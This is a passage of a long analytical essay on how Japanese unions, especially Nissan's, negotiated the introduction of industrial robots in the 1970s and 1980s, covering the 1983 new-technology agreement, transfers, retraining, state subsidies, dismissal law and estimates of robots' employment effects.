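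### Or did the union keep real power?

The best defence of the union comes from the labour researcher Kamii. In *自動車産業における経営管理と組合規制(上)* ("Management and Union Control in the Car Industry, Part 1"), Kamii calls the company "A", but its 1953 strike, 1977 change of president and 1983 agreement on new technology identify it as Nissan. In a study of the same company between 1976 and 1979, Kamii, Saga and Yamamoto had described its union as barely independent of the personnel department. Kamii later criticised that study, including his own part in it, because the team had relied on outside critics and had not approached the company and the union directly.

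For the new study, Kamii's team interviewed managers and union officers at one plant in July 1984. They found the union could restrain management in ways that Saga's account leaves out. Each month the two sides discussed the plant's output, shifts and staffing, and by custom management did not carry out a plan unless the union agreed. The union had many people on the shop floor, which helped it enforce this custom. In one car-body section, 39 of 297 workers held union posts, compared with 20 of 545 in a similar section at Nissan's main rival.

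The second part of Kamii's study, *自動車産業における経営管理と組合規制(下)*, gives an example involving overtime. When production fell 400 cars behind, management asked for an extra hour on three days, and the union allowed it on one. At the rival company, a section manager could order such overtime without asking the union.

The union could also stop production. In February 1981 a worker who was very keen on the company's suggestion scheme got caught in machinery and died. The union blamed the scheme, which it thought management was pushing too hard, and the plant's line stopped for a week. Two or three other plants then had stoppages too. In 1982 Shioji ordered several more, this time to make Nissan sign an agreement on robots. The company signed in March 1983, and the agreement ruled out dismissals caused by new technology.

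A union that only served management would not have fought for the agreement. But according to Saga, Shioji's power rested on older unionists in low-level administrative jobs, which office automation and robots threatened. Shioji may have fought for the agreement to protect them and his own position, although the other members benefited too.

Kamii and Saga partly disagree because they spoke to different people. Kamii's team interviewed managers and union officers, and both the company and the union checked the draft for factual errors. This is a good way to find out how the company and the union dealt with each other, but not whether members were afraid. Saga interviewed workers, who described fear. Both accounts can be right, because a union can stand up to management and still bully its own members.

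### Knowing, refusing and being heard

Nissan's union leaders knew the terms on which robots arrived because they met management every month and held more formal talks when the company planned new equipment. Members knew less, and when Shioji stopped the lines in 1982, nobody told the workers why, although the dispute was about their jobs. Robots began welding at Zama in about 1977, roughly six years before the written agreement.

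Nissan's union had considerable power to refuse, and it used that power to set conditions for robots rather than to keep them out. Its power had limits even before the mid-1980s. It disliked Nissan's practice of sending factory workers to sell cars at dealerships for 18 months, but the number sent rose from about 500 to about 1,000. The company president who took office in 1977 thought that management must be able to act without the union's agreement. In June 1984 Nissan made cooperation with its cost-cutting programme a condition for meeting the union's bonus demand, and the union gave way after a dispute. By 1985 the company was the stronger side and pushed through new rules on overtime and on union work during working hours.

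An individual worker had far less power to refuse. A small rival union from the former Prince Motor company opposed Nissan's planned overtime, and Nissan stopped giving its members overtime. They lost the extra pay and complained to Tokyo's labour commission in 1968. The commission sided with them in 1971, as did the national commission in 1973, by which time their union was down to 90 members. The Tokyo District Court overturned the decision in 1974, but the Supreme Court ruled against Nissan in 1985, 17 years after the complaint.

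Seven members of the same small union also went to court over transfers. Nissan had moved axle production to another plant in 1981 and 1982 and sent machinists to press, body, paint and assembly shops. In March 1986 a district court ruled that Nissan had abused its right to transfer the seven, because it had ignored their experience even though nearby plants had machining work. The other transferred workers probably belonged to the main union, which disapproved of such changes of trade but accepted them as long as nobody lost rank.

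The evidence is clearer on how much say workers had. Kamii found that the union examined every proposed transfer, looking at the person's health, family and chances of promotion, and sometimes rejected management's choice. But ordinary members had no part in deciding how many people would move, and no procedure required anyone to ask the people selected whether they wanted to go, though some supervisors did. The union's shop-floor officers were often supervisors themselves, so a worker with a complaint might have to take it to the boss. Non-regular workers were outside the union and had no say.

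Nissan's union leaders therefore consented to robots and won something in return, while most members complied with what their leaders had agreed. Members had solid reasons to be content with the outcome, above all secure jobs, but they had not chosen it. A later review, *企業別組合の職場規制はどう変わってきたのか* (2023) ("How Has Enterprise Unions' Control of the Workplace Changed?"), describes a similar pattern in enterprise unions generally. Their consultation with management has shifted from limiting how hard people work, to protecting jobs, and then towards getting members to understand and accept what the company does.

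Nissan's workers were probably better placed than most. In other large private companies, according to Kamii, unions went along with staff cuts after the 1973 oil crisis and steadily lost their influence over the shop floor. Many of the unions that told the Japan Institute of Labor they favoured microelectronics may have had much less power to object than Shioji's union had.

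## What did employers promise in writing?

The best-known written promise is the agreement that Nissan and its union signed on 1 March 1983. Nissan promised not to dismiss workers, demote them or cut their pay because of new technology, to consult the union in advance, and to retrain people whose work changed. It did not promise to wait for the union's consent, to ask workers whether they were willing to move, or to share the gains. The national union federations soon drew up longer lists of demands, but their guidelines were not binding on employers.

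### How Nissan came to sign

Nissan had used robots for more than ten years before its union formally asked for an agreement. Kamii dates the request to the autumn of 1981, about a year and a half before the signing. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Shioji, the union's leader, had spent four years negotiating it, a figure that may include informal talks before the formal request.

The union's federation explained its reasons at a convention in the autumn of 1982. It said new technology had not yet cost jobs because production kept rising, but it expected that to change as growth slowed. At the same convention it decided to stop P3, a joint productivity campaign named for productivity, progress and participation. The union complained that the company president had neglected consultation and was using the campaign to chase numerical targets. Its demand for a technology agreement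 came out of the same dispute over whether management had to listen to the union.

Nissan resisted an agreement because it thought one would slow the introduction of robots. The union replied that the introduction would go more smoothly if workers knew what to expect. Shioji said afterwards that the talks had been hard partly because no Japanese company had signed such an agreement before. It is hard to tell how much his line stoppages of 1982 mattered. Kamii compares the union's draft with the final text but does not mention the stoppages, and he admits that he could not learn the details of the dispute.

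Nissan and the union reached the agreement during a conflict. Hata's *1980年代のA自動車の「労使関係」* ("Labour Relations at Car Company A in the 1980s") dates the conflict from June 1977, when a new president took over, to February 1986, when Shioji left the federation's chair. It was the first serious breakdown in their relations since the 1953 strike, and it was at its worst in 1983 and 1984.

### The demands and the text

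In 1982 the union made five demands of Nissan: consultation before new technology arrived, no layoffs because of robots, no demotions or wage cuts, retraining for the workers affected, and a fair share of the productivity gains. The first four reached the final text in some form, so the union appears to have won most of what it wanted.

A fuller nine-point draft, which Kamii obtained from federation officials, makes the result look less favourable. The table compares it with the signed *新技術導入に関する覚書* ("Memorandum on the Introduction of New Technology").

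| Subject | Union's draft | Signed text |
|---|---|---|
| Introducing new technology | Only after consultation and agreement | Consultation, under rules dating from 1955 |
| Information | Plans, effects on members and remedies, in advance | The same |
| Medium- and long-term plans | Consultation | Not mentioned |
| Jobs | No dismissals, temporary layoffs or other changes to employment | No dismissals or temporary layoffs |
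| Rank, pay and conditions | No demotions or worse conditions | No demotions or cuts in pay or conditions |
| Safety and health | Full protection | The same |
| Transfers and changes of trade | Respect for the worker's own wishes, and agreement with the union | Full consideration of the worker's aptitude and ability, and training |
| Training | Placement and training of older workers | Training for members in the workplace concerned |
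| Gains from new technology | Fair shares for the company, members and consumers | Not mentioned |

The text covered automatic and labour-saving equipment that used microelectronics or other advanced technology. Nissan and the union disagreed about its scope, which the union read broadly. At the plant Kamii studied, the two sides at first discussed even minicomputers, but later they talked mostly about robots.

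The union also made promises. In the first clause, both sides accepted that technical progress was essential to the company's survival and agreed to cooperate in introducing it smoothly. In the seventh, they assumed that robots would lead to transfers to other departments and trades, and they regulated how Nissan chose and trained the workers who moved.

The no-dismissal guarantee applied only to dismissals "because of" new technology. Nissan could still have dismissed people because of poor sales, and a worker who lost his job in a slump after robots had taken over his line would have had to show that the robots were the reason. The union's broader phrase, "other changes to employment", might have covered moves to another company's payroll, but the final agreement left it out.

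### What Nissan would not sign

The most important word removed was "agreement". Nissan's president did not want to depend on the union's consent, so the signed text referred back to the 1955 rules on the management council, the main consultation body, and required Nissan only to present its plans and discuss them.

Nissan also refused the union's demand to respect the wishes of workers displaced by robots about their transfers, because it thought this would make new technology hard to introduce. Kamii infers that the company signed only after the union withdrew the demand. The demand was unusual for the union, whose guidance on other transfers was that a worker's "wishes or selfishness" should not decide them.

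Kamii does not explain why the fair-sharing clause disappeared. The clause came almost word for word from the productivity movement's principles of 1955, so Nissan was declining to commit in writing to a principle that Japanese employers had supported in general terms for 28 years. Perhaps Nissan preferred to leave the matter to the yearly talks on wages and bonuses.

The company soon had more bargaining power in those talks. The union had wanted new technology to bring its members a share of the profits, but Nissan's conditions for the bonus in June 1984 included union support for the cost-cutting programme, a sales drive and that year's plan for microelectronic equipment.

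### When the union had to be told

The text required consultation "in advance" but did not specify how early it had to begin. The union had wanted it to start when Nissan first planned the equipment. The timing matters because once a company has ordered a robot, the only questions left are where to put it and who will work with it.

At the plant Kamii studied, the union got more than the text required. Its local officers met management separately when the company planned, installed, tested and started up equipment, and in practice each stage needed their consent. They could object to automation itself. They once stopped a plan to automate the loading of seats because it would have made workers surplus and the manual job did not force anyone into an awkward posture. Kamii could not establish whether this happened before or after the signing.

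Consultation in each section of the plant came later than at higher levels. It started at installation, after the decision to automate had been made. Section officers asked how many people would go, where they would go, and who would learn to operate the robots. Before 1983, managers had usually announced how many workers the new equipment would need without explaining what would happen to the rest.

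Head office could also skip the early stages of the talks. The first equipment covered by the agreement at the plant was an automated assembly line with 15 robots, which was expected to reduce the number of workers needed over two shifts by 30. Head office had planned the line before the agreement was signed, so the talks started only at installation.

### A cheap promise?

Nissan could keep its promise on dismissals without much trouble. Takuro Endo, a managing director, told the Monitor that 5% to 6% of the workers would retire each year and that robots should replace them. The union had 47,000 members, so at that rate between 2,350 and 2,820 people would leave every year. Nissan had about 1,600 robots in 1984. If each did the work of one and a half people, as the Zama foreman Hatsuo Sato estimated for his own welding line, all the robots installed since 1970 did the work of about 2,400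 people, roughly the number who would retire in one year.

The estimate is crude, because one foreman's figure for welding may not hold for painting or assembly. But its order of magnitude explains why Nissan fought harder over consent and transfers than over dismissals. A guarantee against dismissal cost the company little as long as it could leave posts empty and move the remaining workers where it needed them. If workers had gained the right to refuse transfers, the company could no longer have moved them freely.

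The agreement protected existing employees but did not fix the number of jobs. If robots replaced everyone who retired, as Endo suggested, Nissan's workforce would shrink by about a quarter in five years without breaking the agreement. This would hurt school-leavers who might otherwise have been hired, and who were not represented in the talks.

### Why put it on paper?

The union said its proposal simply recorded how the two sides had dealt with each other for years. Lifetime employment and the courts already gave regular workers some protection, although Koshiro points out that no statute required employers to give a reason for dismissing a worker with notice.

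But Nissan had very little in writing. It had a comprehensive labour agreement for only about three years, according to Yoshida (2011), *戦後初期の日産における労働協約の変遷* ("Changes in Nissan's Labour Agreements in the Early Postwar Period"). The first agreement, from August 1946, barred the company from dismissing anyone without the union's approval, which was a much stronger protection than anything in the 1983 text.

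Nissan tried to weaken this in January 1948. It gave notice that it would end the agreement and proposed a new one in which "consult" replaced "approval" in the clause on dismissals. The union answered with its own draft, and the version the two sides settled on in March restored the requirement for union approval. That agreement ended on 7 October 1949, just after Nissan had announced large staff cuts. The union that took over after the 1953 strike did not get another comprehensive agreement, though it signed narrower ones on consultation and on union activities.

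The history can be read in two ways. The 1949 precedent suggests that a written promise is worth little when a company is determined to dismiss people, since even a union veto did not last. But a union that depends on custom is exposed when a new president disregards that custom, as Shioji was after 1977. The written promise gave the union a minimum to fall back on, but that minimum was consultation, whereas the union was used to having its agreement sought.

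### Could the union enforce it?

Under Japan's Trade Union Act, a written agreement signed by an employer and a union is binding and overrides individual contracts with worse terms. Nissan's president and the head of the union both signed the 1983 agreement, so in principle a worker whom Nissan demoted because of a robot could have relied on it in court. The clauses on rank, pay and temporary layoffs probably gave workers more new legal protection than the clause on dismissal, since the courts already restricted dismissals.

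The promise to consult was harder to enforce. The agreement had no penalty, outside arbitrator or complaints procedure, and it didn't say how long talks had to last or what would happen if they failed. The agreement ran for one year at a time and renewed automatically unless one side asked for changes at least a month before it expired, so Nissan could reopen it every winter.

Nissan consulted the union because the union could cause delays. The company had signed the agreement hoping to speed things up, but by the summer of 1984 it believed the agreement had almost stopped new equipment from coming in. Kamii thinks the company was mistaken, but accepts that the procedure had become more laborious. One section manager told him that the assembly line had taken time but had gone well.

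Once the union weakened, Nissan rewrote other rules. In April 1985 a new memorandum let section managers decide on urgent overtime and then inform the union. Each request had previously needed the union's consent. Kamii does not list the technology agreement among the rules overturned by October 1986. Nissan had less reason to attack that agreement because it had never required the union's consent.

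### What the federations asked for

According to Klay, all four of Japan's national union federations had adopted guidelines on microelectronics by 1985, and many union leaders saw the Nissan agreement as only a beginning. The smaller federations acted first. Churitsuroren issued a paper on employment in September 1983, and Shinsanbetsu issued guidelines on work at computer screens in July 1984.

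Domei set out its position in *Harmony between new technology and mankind* (1985), a 34-page English-language brochure. Its five principles were social progress and welfare, assessment, fairness, worker participation, and international cooperation. The assessment principle, which called for studying the effects before any equipment arrived, went furthest beyond Nissan's text. Nissan only had to present the effects it expected, whereas Domei wanted a national institute that could study them independently.

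Domei also took up the points Nissan had refused. It called for rules on sharing the gains and for compulsory consultation from the planning and design stage. It asked for shorter hours, retraining throughout a worker's career, and special protection for women and older workers. It made some demands that no single employer could meet, including economic growth of 5% a year and a new national body in which unions, employers, government and the public would steer technology policy. Domei wanted international labour standards because it feared that rapid automation in Japan would destroy jobs in other countries.

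Denki Roren, the electrical workers' federation, wrote a model agreement for its member unions to propose to their companies. In it, the federation instructed the unions to block equipment that directly cut staff. Klay interprets this as a threat to strike, which unions and employers in Japan normally tried hard to avoid. Nissan's union had accepted that robots would replace workers and bargained over what happened to those workers, so Denki Roren's written position was tougher.

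Sohyo's proposed ban on judging individuals by computer data came from a fear that unrestricted monitoring would make managers more authoritarian and invade workers' privacy. The federation, which had more public employees than any other, accepted that managers needed to know how fast work was going overall. It also opposed basing pay on how well people worked at a computer. Nissan's agreement covered none of this, and did not need to for welding robots, which record little about the people beside them.

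### How many employers signed?

Neither Klay nor Okamuro's review of the Japanese research, *ME化と情報化* ("Microelectronics and Computerisation"), gives a count of signed agreements, but Okamuro confirms that other agreements existed. Individual companies signed them, usually following a standard from an industry federation such as Denki Roren. In West Germany and the Nordic countries, agreements on new technology covered whole industries or the whole country and were more specific than the Japanese ones.

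The Japan Institute of Labor's survey gives some idea of what happened where there was no strong agreement. Many unions consulted over microelectronics had only heard the company explain its plans or given an opinion. Some Japanese researchers criticised this kind of consultation as just a way of passing on information. Others replied that it was never meant to be more than that, since no law required it.

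Nissan's example spread within the car industry. In December 1984 the national confederation of car workers' unions issued a very long checklist for introducing new technology, reportedly based on the experience of Nissan's union. Such a checklist helps a union ask the right questions, but it does not oblige the employer to agree to anything. Unionised parts makers also consulted before they automated, according to a 1985 study by Koshiro and Nagano that Okamuro reviews, though the study attributes the lack of trouble to strong demand.

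The government left employers and unions to settle the terms. The Labour Ministry was concerned that robots could eliminate jobs if the economy stagnated, and some workers had been hurt while programming them. Its white paper for 1984, *昭和59年 労働経済の分析* ("Analysis of the Labour Economy, 1984"), described technical progress as indispensable to Japan's development. It called for making full use of the benefits and dealing quickly with the harm, so that the harm would not hold technology back. These priorities were closer to Nissan's view than to Domei's, and the white paper gave workers no commitments they could hold an employer to.

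## How were displaced workers moved and retrained without dismissals?

Large Japanese companies avoided dismissals mainly because they were growing. A car maker that needed fewer people to build each car could still need more people overall if it sold many more cars. Where it had too many workers, it left vacancies unfilled and moved people to other work. Retraining was usually short, and older skilled workers found it hardest. Some companies with no other work to offer asked people to retire early, and some of those who stayed had nothing useful to do. The state paid part of the cost of keeping workers during slumps, and the courts made dismissal difficult, but no law gave employees the right to be retrained for a new job.

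### What the robots replaced at one car maker

The clearest figures come from Koshiro's study of X Motor, which is almost certainly Nissan, because the two companies' unions made the same five demands in 1982 and won agreements on new technology in the same month of 1983. Koshiro calculated that each of the company's 730 robots replaced 0.7 of a worker per shift. Over two shifts, each robot did the work of 1.4 people, and together they did the work of 1,022, or 1.8% of the company's staff. This is much easier to believe than Kawasaki's claim that one Unimate did the work of twenty, and it is close to the one and a half men per robot that the foreman Hatsuo Sato estimated for his line at Zama.

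The robots were still a good investment. A welding robot cost about 12 million yen and, over two shifts, replaced 1.4 welders who each earned about 5 million yen a year. It therefore saved 7 million yen a year and paid for itself in about 21 months, not counting installation, power and maintenance. On a single shift, it would have saved 3.5 million yen a year and taken almost three and a half years to pay for itself.

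Nine-tenths of the robots were in the body shops, where Koshiro reports that they reduced the number of workers by 4%. About the same proportion retired, so few people, if any, had to move. About 100 workers went to new assembly lines that used robots. Cheaper and better cars then sold more, and employment in the body shops rose somewhat, especially for people who could operate, maintain or program the machines.

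The 4% cannot be the robots' whole effect across the company. If about 920 workers, nine-tenths of 1,022, were 4% of the body shops' staff, the shops would have employed 23,000 people, or 40% of everyone at X Motor. Koshiro may have meant a single plant, or the reduction that remained after rising output had created new work. If he meant the second, retirement alone did not protect the welders' jobs.

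### The condition for avoiding dismissals

A company can avoid dismissals as long as the labour it needs does not shrink faster than people leave. The labour it needs is its output divided by its output per worker. If output grows at a rate *q* in a year and productivity at a rate *p*, the labour needed falls by

1 − (1 + *q*)/(1 + *p*).

A company that fills no vacancies loses a share *a* of its workforce each year through attrition. It can keep everyone else if the fall is no larger than *a*. Rearranged, this gives the slowest output growth that avoids a surplus:

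*q* ≥ (1 + *p*)(1 − *a*) − 1.

X Motor met the condition easily in the 1970s. Between 1970 and 1980 its output rose by 186% and its productivity by 139%, so it needed about 20% more labour in 1980 than in 1970 (2.86/2.39 ≈ 1.2). It would have had no surplus workers even if nobody had retired.

Slower output growth would have made dismissals harder to avoid. Productivity grew by 139% in ten years, or 9.1% a year. If that had continued while 5% to 6% of workers left each year, as the Nissan director Takuro Endo expected, output would have had to grow by roughly 3% a year to keep the remaining workers employed. It had grown by about 11% a year in the 1970s.

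Productivity in car making seems to have risen much more slowly after that. The Labour Ministry's white paper for 1984 puts the rise at about 6.6% between 1979 and 1983, or 1.6% a year, measured by the labour needed to build one car. The number of production workers rose by 0.2% over the same years, and the industry's total workforce, including office staff, by 6.7%. The table shows the output growth that each rate of productivity growth would require.

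| Productivity growth a year | If 2.4% leave | If 5% leave | If 6% leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1% (X Motor, 1970–1980) | +6.5% | +3.6% | +2.6% |
| 1.6% (car making, 1979–1983) | −0.8% | −3.5% | −4.5% |

At the slower rate, car makers could have sold fewer cars every year and still dismissed nobody. Unions were demanding guarantees in a period when the industry could easily provide them. But the two productivity figures may not measure the same thing, because the ministry counted labour per car and Koshiro does not explain how X Motor measured productivity. If the company used the value of its output, a shift to larger and more expensive cars would have counted as productivity growth.

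The 2.4% column matters because Endo's figure is probably too high for retirement alone. Someone who joins at 18 and retires at 60 works for 42 years, so a workforce spread evenly over those ages loses about 2.4% a year to retirement. Endo must also have counted people who left earlier. Koshiro's model of a company that has stopped growing assumes such departures, because workers who lose the contest for promotion are expected to quit. Resignations tend to fall when other employers stop hiring, which is when a company most needs them, and fewer people were already leaving Nissan in 1983. With productivity growing at its 1970s rate and only retirements reducing the workforce, output would have had to grow by 6.5% a year.

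The condition also treats all workers as interchangeable. A company can meet it on average while having too many welders and too few electricians. It then has to move or train surplus workers to fill the vacancies. A company that only just meets the condition hires nobody, which leaves fewer jobs for school-leavers.

Robots had a small part in this. Over ten years they replaced 1.8% of X Motor's staff, about a third of the number who left in a single year by Endo's figure. They made up only 2.6% of the value of the company's depreciable assets. Koshiro says their effect on productivity is hard to separate from that of other automation, better-organised production and suggestions from quality circles, the small groups in which workers discussed improvements.

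### Overtime, vacancies and transfers

After the 1973 oil crisis, according to Koshiro, major firms reduced the labour they used by cutting overtime, laying off temporary workers, stopping recruitment, leaving vacancies open and moving people to other shops, plants and related companies.

Nissan could cut working hours substantially without dismissals by reducing overtime. Kamii gives the company's normal working year as 1,992 hours, or 166 a month, and union members worked another 27 hours of overtime a month in 1983, about 14% of their total hours. Overtime fell from 27.3 hours a month in 1985 to 14.5 in 1986. This cut total working time by almost 7%, more than Endo expected to save by not replacing the workers who left in a year. Workers lost wages as a result, and many relied on overtime pay to cover their living costs.

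Transfers were common, at least among large firms. *Japanese Industrial Relations and Law with Reference to Introduction of High Tech* (Kuwahara, 1984) cites a MITI survey, reported in June 1983, of 2,000 companies with at least 300 employees each. The survey found that 62% of them had transferred workers because of robots and that few had discharged anyone. The percentage counts companies, so it doesn't show how many workers were transferred.

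At the Nissan plant that Kamii studied, transfers were rare. In the first seven months of 1984 the plant sent one worker to another plant and received none, and nobody moved permanently between its sections. The automated assembly line displaced 30 workers, but the assembly section had been short of staff, so supervisors found them other jobs there. Nobody had to change trade. Kamii thinks the union's control over transfers was probably the main reason there were so few, though the distance between Nissan's plants also made managers reluctant. Nissan's main rival moved people between plants much more freely.

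Larger moves needed years of preparation. Nissan first discussed a new plant with the union in 1972 and opened it in December 1976. The two sides agreed that workers would move with their work. Nissan recruited local people as the new plant's core staff, trained them on the job at an existing plant for two or three years, and moved them when production began. This had little to do with robots, but it is a better example of a planned transfer than anything Kamii found in the plant's response to automation.

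Nissan also sent factory workers to car dealerships, which kept them employed outside its plants, though the purpose was to raise sales. In May 1985 it sent 900 employees, equal to about 2% of the union's members. A Nissan spokesman told The Christian Science Monitor that the company was expanding into new fields, such as space rockets, to absorb surplus workers. Nissan needed these other jobs because automation had reduced factory work. At Zama, six people watched over the machines where 100 welders had once worked.

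Most employees accepted transfers ordered by the company. Kuwahara explains that Japanese companies hired people as members of the firm and not for a particular job, so a change of job did not feel like losing something they owned. The law also gave them little reason to resist, since no statute generally restricted transfers within a company. Employers had to tell new recruits where they would work and what they would do, but the Tokyo District Court treated these details as an opening proposal that could change. However, one district court cancelled a transfer because it completely changed the job the worker had agreed to and the employer had not asked for consent.

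A worker whose job had gone to a robot could be dismissed for refusing the new job the company offered him. Kobayashi (1987) reprints parts of another car maker's labour agreement in *A自動車工業株式会社ならびにM自動車製作所の概要* ("Overview of A Motor Company and Its M Works"). The company can be identified as Mitsubishi Motors from the models it built. Its 1983 agreement let it dismiss a worker as a punishment for defying a work order without good reason, and an order to move to another shop would normally count as a work order.

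### What retraining consisted of

X Motor sent maintenance and operating workers to the robot makers for technical instruction, after which the workers could program the machines. These courses, like the three months of training at Zama, suited people who already knew the work, because a welder teaching a robot its movements knows what a good weld requires.

Many workers could build on their existing skills. According to the Labour Ministry's white paper, the skills required had changed in two-thirds of the production processes that received microelectronic (ME) equipment. Where skills changed, workers needed new skills as well as their old ones in 63% of processes, and the old skills had become useless in 15%, or about one in ten of all the processes that received ME equipment.

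The ministry uses machine tools to explain why workers' old knowledge often remained useful. On an ordinary machine tool, a machinist decides the order of the cuts, chooses and prepares the tools, sets up the metal and turns the handles. A numerically controlled machine did the work of turning the handles, but somebody still had to plan the cuts, which required much the same knowledge as before, and turn the plan into a program. While the machine cut the metal, the operator could look after others, so the factory needed fewer machinists. In about 40% of the processes with new equipment, companies had reduced the number of workers or removed them altogether, while in 4.5% they had added some.

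Mitsubishi Electric had a harder problem when it automated a lift factory near Nagoya and had no work left for a large group of skilled workers. It set up a school that taught the basics of the new technology for five hours a week over six months, a total of about 130 hours, or a little over three weeks of full-time work. Many of the middle-aged students struggled. The plant's manager, Toshio Kitaoka, told the Monitor that automation had "split the work force" between people who were ready for the challenge and people who felt they could never catch up.

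A 130-hour course can introduce someone to electronics but can hardly replace decades of practice at a trade. Neither Koshiro nor the Monitor reports how many people finished their training, what work they did afterwards or whether they were still doing it a few years later. Without that information, we cannot tell how far retraining, rather than growth and attrition, kept people employed.

### Subsidiaries, weeding and "voluntary" retirement

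At another of Mitsubishi Electric's Nagoya plants, some skilled middle-aged men did not want to retrain and insisted on continuing to work with their hands. The company created a subsidiary to maintain and repair the new machines and transferred 200 men to it. A company official said there was a long waiting list to join. This was a good solution for those who got in, because it gave them necessary work that used their skills, but the waiting list suggests there was not enough of this work for everyone who wanted it.

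A subsidiary is a different employer, so the law treated such a move more strictly than a transfer between shops. Kuwahara explains that an employer normally needed the worker's consent, unless its work rules or collective agreement already provided for transfers to affiliated companies. If they did, it could legally discharge a worker who refused. The employer drew up the work rules, so a company could prepare for such transfers long before it needed them.

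The arrangement broke down when a company had no other jobs for surplus workers. Morio Wagatsuma had worked on a cash register assembly line for 19 years when his employer automated it. The company could not transfer the surplus workers, so it asked for volunteers to retire. Those who stayed without work attended study meetings or did maintenance and weeding while their colleagues watched from the windows. Wagatsuma called it "upsetting and demoralizing". He left for a job at a wholesale fruit and vegetable market, where he was unhappy that his skills were no use.

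The Labour Ministry's survey found dismissals or requests for voluntary redundancy at only 0.4% of plants using ME equipment, but it covered only plants with at least 100 workers, which left out many of the small subcontractors. It also could not have counted people who resigned before anyone asked them to go, such as Mineo Chiba, a trained lathe operator who left a car-parts subcontractor to carve beef. He counts as a voluntary departure in the statistics, as do people who leave because they would otherwise spend their days weeding.

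Voluntary retirement also happened on a large scale. More than 10,000 workers left Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in the years after the first oil crisis, when depressed industries such as shipbuilding offered severance payments to those who agreed to leave. The cause was a collapse in orders, not robots, but car workers could have left in similar numbers if sales had fallen as far, because attrition could not have reduced the workforce fast enough.

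### What the state paid for

The state helped mainly by subsidising companies that kept their workers during a slump. Parliament passed the Employment Insurance Act in December 1974, after the oil crisis. The old system had paid people once they were unemployed, and the new one also tried to prevent unemployment. According to Ohtake (2004), in *Structural Unemployment Measures in Japan*, the Minister of Labour named industries in which output and employment were falling, and companies in those industries could claim part of the cost of paying workers while operations stopped, training them, or moving them to related firms. *Human Resource Management* reports that the money came from the employment insurance fund.

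These subsidies supported steps companies were already taking and made it cheaper to keep employees who had no work to do. But companies qualified because their industry was in decline, so a car maker that installed robots while its sales were rising could not claim for the workers the robots replaced. The scheme would have become important to car workers if automation had coincided with a slump. It has lasted, and JILPT's *Evaluating Special Measures for Employment Adjustment Subsidy during the COVID-19 Crisis* (2025) studies the expanded version the government introduced in the pandemic.

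The government also helped older people who had lost their jobs. From 1978 it paid employers three-fifths of the wages of newly hired middle-aged and elderly workers, or four-fifths if the employer was a small or medium-sized firm. The subsidy lasted a year for workers aged 45 to 54 and a year and a half for those aged 55 to 64. To qualify, employers had to increase either the number of older people they hired or older people's share of new staff. It was the closest thing to public insurance for a skilled worker in his fifties whose company no longer wanted him, though the payment went to his new employer.

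### How the courts limited dismissal

Japan's Civil Code lets an employer end an open-ended contract at two weeks' notice, and the Labour Standards Act of 1947 extended the notice to thirty days. Neither law required a reason for dismissal, but in the 1950s lower courts began to cancel unreasonable dismissals as an abuse of the employer's rights (Sugeno and Yamakoshi, *Dismissals in Japan*, 2014). The Supreme Court endorsed this approach in two cases between 1975 and 1977. Parliament wrote the rule into statute in 2003 and moved it to the Labour Contract Act in 2007.

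From the late 1970s the courts developed four tests for dismissals on economic grounds:

- whether the company really needed to reduce its workforce
- whether it had tried to avoid dismissals
- whether it had chosen the people fairly and by objective criteria
- whether it had consulted the union or the workers properly

Under the second test, an employer was supposed to look for other jobs for its workers before dismissing anyone. This explains much of why companies used attrition, transfers and secondments, which were also customary at large firms. A company that skipped these steps risked losing in court. Kuwahara expected judges to apply the tests to workers displaced by new technology, although the leading cases involved dismissals with other causes.

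If a court cancelled a dismissal, the employer had to pay the lost wages, but the worker had no right to return to work. The tests did not forbid dismissals either. The Mitsubishi Motors agreement of 1983 required management to discuss the numbers with the union in the company's highest joint council if it planned to dismiss many members for "unavoidable" business reasons. Nissan's promise of the same year went further and ruled out any dismissals caused by new technology.

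### Was there a right to retraining?

Japanese workers had no general legal right to retraining. A 1958 vocational training law asked employers to make an effort to train their staff but did not entitle individuals to a course. The subsidies of 1975 went to companies that chose to train people. A later version of the insurance law, Japanese Law Translation's *Employment Insurance Act* (1974), lists a skill acquisition allowance only among the benefits for insured people who are looking for work, so workers who were still employed but whose trade had disappeared did not qualify.

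The training clauses in the Nissan union's 1983 agreement were legally binding. But the company decided what training was necessary and what suited each worker's aptitude, and workers could not use the clauses to demand a particular course or trade.

The courts gave employers an indirect incentive to retrain or reassign workers. Sugeno and Yamakoshi write that when an employer dismisses an ordinary long-term employee for poor performance, judges consider whether it first offered help, including training, or tried to find a more suitable job. Under that approach, a company that moved a lathe operator to a computer and dismissed him for being slow, without training him, would have had a weak case, though he could use that argument only after losing his job.

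The government introduced its first training subsidy paid directly to workers in December 1998, long after the robot boom had ended. People in the employment insurance scheme could claim up to 200,000 yen towards a course once they had completed it, so the first payments came in March 1999. By August 2000, about 262,000 people had received an average of about 94,000 yen each. Ohtake considered even the maximum too little to pay for proper vocational training.

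## Did robots reduce employment in Japan?

Robots probably did not reduce total employment in Japan, but they did reduce the share of people doing routine work. In the main study, Adachi and colleagues conclude that robots created jobs, but this is less certain because it depends heavily on data from after 2012. No study separates the effect of robots from the effect of union agreements about robots.

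### Substitution and scale

Robots affect employment in two opposite ways. The substitution effect reduces jobs because machines do tasks that workers used to do. The scale effect adds jobs because robots make products cheaper, so firms sell more.

A hypothetical factory employs 100 workers at 5 million yen each a year and spends another 500 million on steel, energy and other inputs, so its total costs are 1 billion yen. If it installs robots that do the work of 20 people for 50 million yen a year, half of what those people cost, its total costs fall by 5% and it needs only 80 workers to make the same number of products.

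If the factory passes the whole saving on to its customers and sales rise by 2% for every 1% off the price, sales go up by 10% and the factory needs 88 workers. The substitution effect removes 20 jobs and the scale effect restores 8. Sales would have to rise by 25%, or 5% for every 1% off the price, for the factory to need 100 workers again.

Workers fare better when robots become cheaper without taking over new tasks. If the price of robots later halves, the factory's costs fall by another 2.6%, sales rise by about 5%, and employment goes up to about 93.

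Researchers can get different answers depending on whose jobs they count. If a factory that installs robots wins customers from a rival, a study of single firms will show a gain in jobs, while a study of the whole industry will also include the rival's losses. People who lose factory work may also find jobs in shops or offices, which only a regional or national study can detect. In *Robots and Jobs*, the leading American study, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) call the loss of work to robots the displacement effect. Their productivity effect includes the extra demand for labour in other tasks and industries.

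### A price for each industry's robots

As with the tax break, Adachi and colleagues had to separate the effect of robots from the effect of growth, and here they used robot prices instead of robot numbers. They digitised the Japan Robot Association's yearly surveys of robot makers, which record how many robots the makers shipped to each industry for each use between 1978 and 2017, and their total value. Dividing the value by the number gives an average price for each use.

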